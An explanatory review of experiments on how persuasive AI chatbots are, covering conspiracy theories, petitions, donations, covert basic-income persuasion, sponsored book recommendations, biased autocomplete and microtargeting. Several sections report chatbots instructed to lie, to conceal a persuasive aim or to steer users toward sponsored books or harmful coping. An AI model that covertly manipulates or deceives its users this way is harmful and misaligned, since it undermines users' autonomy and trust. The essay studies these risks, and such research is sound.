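Liu and colleagues found that people can become more sceptical when they have some way of checking. They gave 888 people a quiz with a cash reward for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People got 70% right working alone, 82% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, had smaller effects in both directions. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no better than the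 humans overall, though it was better at misleading people.

Claude's advantage over humans shrank by about one percentage point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When people had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. Stafford expected this kind of self-correction. But it depended on people knowing some of the answers, and users who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy usually don't know them.

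### Conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested whether AI is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and classified about nine in ten as false. In the first two experiments and the one with the newer models, the researchers allowed the chatbots to lie.

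| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory, in points | Change when arguing against it | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
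| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |

On average, GPT-4o was as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. There was some sign that refuting a theory produced more large changes of belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

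Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while its effectiveness at refuting them stayed about the same. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less convincing than it had been without the instruction.

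It still had some effect, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can leave out context or put two unrelated facts side by side so that they look connected. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, yet it made far fewer false claims than the other two. An accuracy rule that checks one statement at a time would miss much of this, and so would a user who looked up each claim.

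A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a company can build a capable model that resists this use. But the safeguard protects users from other people's instructions, and wouldn't necessarily stop the company itself from training a model to mislead.

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants about the deception and had an AI correct the false claims. Participants' belief then fell below its level before the conversation. People misled outside an experiment would seldom get a correction this quick and specific, least of all from whoever misled them.

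### How long the effects last

Most opinion change from a single conversation disappears within a year. In the 19-model study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after a similar time. In the debater study, which had the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

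A shift of 1.9 points most of a year after one chat is small but surprising. It makes it less likely that participants had only given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also counts against the idea that a large amount of text produces only shallow agreement, since the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than the humans' did. But a campaign that persuaded someone in January would have very little of that effect left by November. Kalla and Broockman found that human campaigners' early successes also faded before election day.

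The 2024 experiments in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories remain an exception, because the effect had not faded after two months. The effect of learning that a specific piece of evidence is wrong may last longer than a change of opinion about a policy, because people keep hearing both sides of policy debates.

People talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody knows how that affects these figures. A weekly conversation might renew the effect before it fades, but it might also give people more chances to notice a slant, as the quiz-takers did with Claude. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased.

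### Signing petitions and giving money

Most of this research measures what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether people signed real petitions. About 15,000 British adults talked to an AI, and in most of these conversations it argued for a cause such as electoral reform, nuclear disarmament or better treatment of farmed pigs. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. To be counted as signing, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

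The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. They had less effect on how much money people gave or raised. In the first experiment, people gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition, out of bonuses of between 50p and £4. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

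The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and neither experiment found a detectable correlation between the effects of the chatbot's versions on opinion and on signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7.

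That does not show that opinions and actions are unrelated. The first experiment compared 15 versions with only about 430 people in each, so chance alone would have moved the estimates for signing by a couple of points, and such random error hides correlations. The second experiment compared only eight versions. Still, the difference between the methods is hard to dismiss, because in both experiments how much people felt they had learned strongly predicted changes in opinion but did not predict signing.

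A plausible explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among those who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already dislikes the way pigs are kept has little to learn from an argument about it, but may not have signed anything yet. Similarly, human canvassers can raise turnout but have almost no average effect on which candidate people prefer.

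A chatbot could covertly influence politics by prompting only one side's supporters to act, and a survey of opinions might not detect this.

The debater study also tested charitable donations. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6, or, as a control, to an AI about something neutral, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, because similar information had worked reasonably well for petitions. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvasser group nor the Claude group gave detectably more than the control group.

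Public statements may be harder to shift than donations. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok increased that share by less than nine points, an increase that could have been due to chance, even though both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may be reluctant to repeat in public something they only half believe. The participants never published the posts, so the experiment measured only intentions.

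### Paid attention and cheap actions

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study for money. They usually talked for seven to 14 minutes, which is a long time to spend on a policy they had not chosen. In the text-message campaign, only 1.7% of voters replied. Moving each person who replied by 13 points would have shifted average opinion among all those targeted by about 0.2 points. Participants in the 19-model study could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average. Some people evidently find these conversations interesting, though these participants had already signed up for a survey.

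The actions also required little effort or sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people donated from money they had received minutes earlier. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to change their vote, give regularly from their own income or accept a vaccination they had refused. Those decisions also leave people more time to reconsider, talk to a friend or hear from the other side.

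Almost all the conversations were in writing and with a stranger. People can be more persuasive when they know each other, which gives a doctor or an old friend an advantage that a champion debater lacks. The debater study therefore does not show that AI is more persuasive than the people who influence us most, or how persuasive a chatbot might become after someone has relied on it for a year.

A more decisive experiment would take place in a chatbot that people already use for their own purposes. With their general consent, researchers could randomly vary whether it argued for a position when a relevant subject came up, and follow them for months. Velez and colleagues did something close to this when they tested hidden persuasion for eight weeks. The next step would be to measure actions that take time, effort or money, using records instead of self-reports. American states keep public records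 of who voted, but not how they voted, so turnout would be the easiest place to start.

Such an experiment should also include a group that hears from chatbots on both sides. If two equally persuasive chatbots cancelled each other out, the main danger would be one side having much better access to users. If people instead followed whichever chatbot made more claims, the advantage would go to whoever could afford the most capable model. If opinions barely moved in either group over several months of ordinary use, the 13-point shifts would mainly be evidence of how people respond when they are paid to listen.

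## Hidden persuasion inside the chatbots people use

In most of the experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. A company that wanted to influence the users of its own chatbot would already have their attention, but the users would choose the subject. The company would have to work its argument into conversations about recipes, spreadsheets and job applications, and would prefer that nobody noticed.

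### Eight weeks of arguments about basic income

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to test this. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The service offered web search and voice conversations and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips so that they would get used to the service and trust it.

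On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. One group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction, and 1,106 kept the ordinary one. The other 632 also kept the ordinary one, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the view of universal basic income that the user had expressed beforehand. The chatbot was to add a sentence or two about basic income only when the conversation already touched on something related, such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation. If another AI judged that an insertion in the last paragraph of a reply looked forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. The chatbot's purpose was hidden from users, but they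 knew they were talking to an AI in a research study, and the consent form had mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many people have no firm opinion, and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. AI companies might also want to promote it. Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

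Even so, the chatbot had trouble finding chances to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected it to do so with nearly everyone, but after five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the users it was supposed to persuade. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the users it was supposed to persuade.

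Most political subjects would have given a chatbot far fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. That is about as much as a single campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments. The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. In the imaginary referendum, the hidden arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

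The effect of the hidden arguments is so small that it is hard to be sure it exists. It passed the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, and the one-point shift in the referendum could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. They found no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that the effect was building up.

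### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Some of that gap exists because many users never heard the hidden arguments, and the rest because the arguments did less to those who heard them. The hidden instruction raised exposure to the arguments by 51 percentage points, which puts the effect on the people it reached at about 0.068. (The 51 points are lower than the 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side.) The gap can then be split into two factors:

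0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (1 / 0.51) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5

If the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have roughly doubled but still been only a fifth of the open conversation's. By Velez and colleagues' own figures, the weakness of the message mattered more than the rarity of persuasive conversations in ordinary use, which they emphasise heavily. The factor of five is imprecise because the confidence interval for the effect on people reached runs from zero to 0.136, so the true factor could be less than three or much more than five.

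The effect was probably weak because the chatbot said so little. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named the policy totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who saw any of its arguments saw them in fewer than three conversations on average. They therefore read roughly 150 words on the subject in eight weeks, fewer than the other group read in one sitting. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, a passing remark should have very little effect.

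The effect also had time to fade. People in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while those in the hidden group might have heard their last argument weeks before. The researchers looked separately at people who had talked about something relevant in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure and about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Fading may therefore account for a factor of two in the remaining gap, and weaker arguments for a factor of two and a half. This is tentative, because the researchers did the analysis after seeing the main result, and people who discuss money on a given day may differ from others.

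The chatbot was also worse at arguing against basic income than for it, and often began its case against the policy by describing the benefits. It moved supporters of basic income by only 0.022 standard deviations, about a twentieth of what an open conversation achieved with them, and opponents by 0.057, about a quarter of what an open conversation achieved with them. A company with a better-written instruction might therefore have persuaded people somewhat more with the same number of openings, although estimates for parts of the sample are even less certain than the overall one.

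More exposure did not clearly increase persuasion. Before the experiment, the researchers estimated how many openings for persuasion each person's usual conversations would offer. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because even the top third had fewer than two such conversations on average. If each conversation had shifted opinions by the same small amount, the experiment would probably have been too small to detect the difference.

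### Hiding the purpose and waiting for the subject

The open chatbot both revealed its aim and got a whole conversation about its subject, so comparing it with the hidden chatbot can't separate the effects of these two differences. The side experiment on social media helps separate them, because the researchers told that chatbot to hide its aim but paid users to discuss its subject. The initial effect was 0.17 standard deviations, five times as large as in the main test. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

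The social media result suggests that a chatbot can hide its purpose and still persuade people, as long as it gets to discuss the subject properly. The result is not directly comparable with the 0.36 for basic income, because the subject was different and the control group heard a balanced account instead of nothing.

Hiding the source may matter even less. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Claude told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human. Both versions were equally persuasive straight afterwards, and after five weeks they differed by 0.018 points on a five-point scale, far too little to distinguish from chance.

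### What users noticed

People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that the service was biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially. This is plausible, but they measured what people said, not whether they stopped using the service. Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction trusted the service as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payments may have kept some of them from leaving, and in ordinary use they could have switched to a competitor.

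The open conversation raised people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the hidden arguments. The hidden arguments produced about a tenth of the opinion change and slightly less than a tenth of the suspicion. The two suspicion ratings are not strictly comparable, because one concerned a single conversation and the other a service people had used for months. But they suggest that the hidden chatbot avoided notice largely by saying less, which also made it less persuasive.

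A company could try to escape this by arguing more forcefully, but users might like the replies less. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to raise basic income and generated an openly persuasive reply to each one. A model trained to predict people's preferences scored the chatbot's original, more restrained reply higher in 67% of cases.

### Choosing a book

Hidden persuasion has worked much better in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the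 time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

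The chatbot that persuaded 61.2% of people made no effort to be subtle, but shoppers weren't told that it was promoting particular books. Only the version with warnings and labels disclosed this. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot concealed its aim, 14.6% of people reported any bias.

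Concealment made the chatbot less effective because it had to hold back some of its sales talk. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the unsubtle one raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and the concealed one raised it by 14. The persuasion rates were about 47% and 19%. So the concealed chatbot persuaded roughly one in five people who would otherwise have chosen another book to take a sponsored one, and few of them noticed the sales pitch.

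The chatbot praised sponsored books and connected them to the tastes the shopper had described. It played down other books by adding warnings or giving them flat, brief descriptions. These warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of which conversations ended with a sponsored book. Because the chatbot decided when to use them, they may not have caused the choices. If they did, that would help explain why so few people noticed, since a shopper reading a dull description can't tell that the chatbot could have written a better one.

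Shoppers who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so they can't rule out that labels help a little. The labels gave shoppers a reason to discount the chatbot's arguments, but the labelled chatbot still argued for the sponsored books in almost the same way as the unlabelled one.

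### Why shopping may be different

When someone asks a chatbot for a book recommendation, they have already raised the subject and want to be told what to choose, so the chatbot can use its whole answer to serve the hidden aim. It also controls how the alternatives look. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look the books up elsewhere, which gave the chatbot more of this control than it would have in a real shop.

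The shoppers probably didn't care much which book they got. After choosing, they could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and 61% to 70% of each group took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues note that people who had been persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else, and infer that the chatbot had really convinced them. The result may also mean that few people in any group felt strongly. When shoppers learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

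Shoppers also lost little by being steered, because the software picked the sponsored book at random from five that matched their request, so it was usually about as suitable as the rest. On basic income, by contrast, the chatbot argued against an opinion that most users already held. The results also measure different things. A small preference can decide which of five similar books someone picks, but it would barely change their score on an attitude scale.

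Salvi and colleagues note that real shoppers could be easier or harder to influence than the people in their study, which tested one cheap product in one session. People might think harder about a laptop or a loan, and over time they might grow more suspicious of a shop's chatbot or more trusting of it. A real advertiser could also match products to customers instead of choosing them at random.

Personal advice may resemble shopping in this respect. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas to discuss with an AI assistant. In dilemmas about emotional problems, people shifted towards a harmful way of coping 42.3% of the time when the assistant had a hidden aim of promoting it, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. About 86% called the assistant with the hidden aim helpful, almost the same share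 as for the neutral one. Giving the assistant with the hidden aim a list of established manipulation tactics made it no more effective overall. But the problems were invented and had a fixed set of options, and people may be more careful with their own problems.

### Political questions on which people have no firm view

If people are easier to influence when their preferences are weak, a chatbot should also have more influence on obscure political questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans ask a chatbot about topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The chatbot was either neutral or had an undisclosed liberal or conservative slant. Most participants began by asking it to explain the topic. Those given a slanted chatbot often moved towards its position,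 even when that was the other party's position.

The participants also consulted the chatbot while dividing a city's spare funds among four services. Democrats who got the conservative chatbot reduced education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. The experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5. The researchers also required at least three exchanges on each task, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such conversations happen.

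Conversations about voting seem to be a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. But if people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, 0.01% would still be 10,000 requests a day for advice on how to vote. People who raise politics tend to be politically engaged, and they are probably hard to sway on a presidential race. Even an engaged voter, though, may have had no opinion on some of the 14 propositions on California's ballot in November 2026.

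### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can introduce a slant through the sentence completions it suggests, without holding a conversation. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for favourable suggestions and 0.19 for critical ones. Only 10% of people who agreed with the suggestions noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who didn't agree.

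Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the arguments alone changed people's minds. If they had, the posts should have become more slanted as people read more suggestions, but they were slanted from the first sentence. People may instead have written what was convenient and then inferred their opinions from it. The evidence for this is not very strong, because a suggestion can affect the sentence someone is writing without persuading them.

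Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested this in 2026. In the first of their two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect on another group, so the suggestions did more than pass on information.

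About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions were also closer to the AI's. This result alone could mislead, because people who refuse help may have held different opinions to begin with. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, partly addressed this problem by measuring opinions weeks in advance. People who saw biased suggestions about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking moved away from their earlier answers, while the control group didn't.

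About three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

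Naaman also points out that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could decide an election. A biased writing assistant might well reach that many people, but it would have to reach them while they were writing about the right subject. The half-point shift is about the same as the one from an open conversation about basic income, and in both cases the researchers assigned the subject and measured only short-term effects. Few people write essays about fracking in an ordinary week, and an assistant that completes emails to colleagues would, like the basic income chatbot, have few chances to persuade.

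### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay to get people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues examined whether this is worth the money. In their experiments, a conversation with a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human speaker. When support for a policy on college fees was measured about a month later, each had raised it by about five percentage points.

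To estimate the cost of the video, they assumed that it would be much less effective outside an experiment, where people don't pay close attention to advertisements. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At $50 for every thousand views, the cost per persuaded voter is

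($50 / 1,000) / 0.0005 = $100

The researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot in three ways. A conversation cost $3.68 through advertisements on Meta's platforms, $2.64 through advertisements with a $1 reward, and $2.39 through a site that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole five-point effect, so they divided each cost by 0.05 to get $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

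The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on discounting its effect by less than the video's. If the video kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert expected, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage with it than those in the experiments. It makes sense to discount the chatbot by less than the video, because someone who types a reply must be paying some attention. But nobody knows how much less, and a modest change in the assumption reverses the ranking. The "persuaded voters" are only people whose answer to a survey question changed.

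The chatbot was also difficult to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. The recruitment site had about 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them took part, about 5,500 voters would be persuaded.

These estimates apply to a campaign that invites strangers to a political conversation. The owner of a popular chatbot would pay almost nothing to add a hidden instruction, but would risk losing users or being caught. If the instruction persuaded one person in a hundred, a company with 50 million users could persuade 500,000. However, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish their one-point estimate from zero, and they got it with paid users and a home page that encouraged people to talk about economics.

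### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Velez and colleagues give reasons why their result could be too high or too low. Basic income was an easy subject, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed some version of it, and paying participants produced more conversations than ordinary use would. But the instruction was deliberately restrained. A company could use post-training or slant the sources its chatbot cites. It could also push users left or right on every subject, which would create many more openings but give outsiders more chances to detect the bias. The participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the arguments began, and they knew they were in a study. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the last one because the effect was so small, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

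Repeating the experiment on another subject would leave the main question open, because it would again compare a brief hidden remark with a long open argument. A better design would vary length and disclosure separately in a chatbot that people already use. With users' general consent, researchers could randomly decide whether the chatbot was given an aim, whether it disclosed that aim, and whether it argued for it in one sentence or throughout its answer. The experiment would need to run only when users raised a relevant subject themselves, and to cover shopping, well-known political issues and obscure ballot measures. If the chatbot influenced choices of books and obscure measures but not opinions on immigration, the likely explanation would be the strength of people's existing views. If full answers had an effect on every subject and passing remarks had none, the likely explanation would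 be the length of the argument.

The sample would have to be very large. Velez and colleagues measured their main effect with a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, as large as the effect itself. Cutting that margin to a third would take nine times as many people, or about 23,000, for a single comparison. Only the companies that run the most popular chatbots could easily find that many. Outsiders would have reason to trust the results only if they could check the instructions and analyse the data themselves.

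## Whether tailoring messages to individuals adds power

Tailoring means fitting a message to facts known or inferred about one person. The best-known political example is the work of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm had Facebook data on about 50 million voters. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at changing people's votes by inferring their personalities from their online behaviour and exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The firm closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations.

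Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report that a British parliamentary committee called this kind of targeting "more invasive than obviously false information" and thought it contributed to a crisis in democracy. That judgement doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes. Simchon and colleagues think the firm's claims were most likely exaggerated and that its effect is hard to establish. Measuring it would require comparing voters who got the tailored ads with similar voters who got ordinary ones, and nobody has published such a comparison.

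AI has revived the worry by making tailored messages easy to write. Jacob Teeny, who studies persuasion, calls the result "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight. Burtell and Woodside support the claim that personalisation works with a survey in which 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. But people may like personalised service without being any easier to persuade.

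### Finding the facts and fitting the message

To tailor a message, a persuader first has to learn something about the person. Campaigns can get age, sex and party from voter databases and infer much of the rest. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies which found that online data reliably reveal many personal characteristics, including sexual orientation. They also cite a finding that a computer given 300 of someone's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, cite studies that used language models to infer personal attributes from Reddit posts and psychological traits from Facebook status updates. People's messages to chatbots are similar to these posts, and often more private.

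The persuader then fits a message to the person, either by picking an existing one or by writing a new one. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish adapting to someone's views from adapting to their psychological traits. They see little harm in personalisation itself. For example, it is rational to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. They see harm in uses such as exploiting a neurotic person's anxieties, or leaving out whatever contradicts a user's belief that humans aren't changing the climate.

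To find out whether tailoring adds anything, researchers have to compare it with the best single message for everyone. A comparison with no message only shows that the message works. Suppose half of a campaign's audience is young and half is old. Ad A moves the young by 6 points and the old by 2, while ad B moves the young by 3 and the old by 4. Ad A is the better one to send to everybody, with an average effect of 4. Sending each group the ad that suits it gives an average of 5, so the gain from tailoring is

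(6 + 4) / 2 − (6 + 2) / 2 = 1 point

If ad A had also worked better on old people, tailoring would have gained nothing, however much the campaign knew about them. Tailoring therefore helps only when different people respond best to different messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similar effects for different kinds of viewer, which leaves little to gain from tailoring.

Many experiments compare a message that fits the person with one that fits someone else. In the example, sending each group the wrong ad has an average effect of 2.5 points, so this comparison would give a tailoring benefit of 2.5 points instead of 1.

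### Tailored advertisements and written messages

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues made the right comparison, between targeted ads and the best single ad, using video ads made by people. They first showed more than 23,000 participants many ads supporting either an immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then tested the model's choices on another 5,000 people. According to MIT News' *Study*, choosing the ad by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everybody the best single ad. Using up to four characteristics added nothing. The gain differed a lot between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment on a different kind of campaign. Since political ads usually have small effects, a 70% improvement may be a fraction of a point.

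In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to write messages matched to a person's personality, morals or politics. Across 1,788 participants, the matched messages had a statistically significant advantage in 20 of 33 tests. Most of these tests compared them with messages written for other kinds of people.

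Only the last experiment used a generic ad for comparison. The researchers knew the participants' personalities from earlier surveys, and ChatGPT wrote each participant an ad for a weekend in Rome. It offered disorganised people a trip without schedules, and extraverts a chance to make friends and dance all night. Participants said how much they would pay, but didn't buy anything. Those who saw a personalised ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a generic one first. When the same people rated both ads, the difference was $58. For Nike sneakers, the gain was about $5 and could have been due to chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday offers more to personalise than a shoe.

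Simchon and colleagues found that people rated real political ads from Facebook as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their level of one personality trait, openness to experience. When ChatGPT rewrote the ads to suit more or less open people, the effect of matching was less than half as large, and with the older GPT-3 it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers calculate that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of 100,000. However, they counted anyone who rated an ad above the middle of a five-point scale as persuaded, and people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds.

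*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), the largest early test with a language model, measured opinions directly and found no benefit from tailoring. The researchers collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words. Some participants got a message based on up to nine of their own characteristics, some got one based on false characteristics, and others got a generic one. The table shows how far each kind moved opinion compared with no message.

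| Issue | Tailored to the person, in points | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The comparison with generic messages matters because tailoring looks powerful on NATO if one only compares messages based on true facts with messages based on false ones. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no detectable difference.

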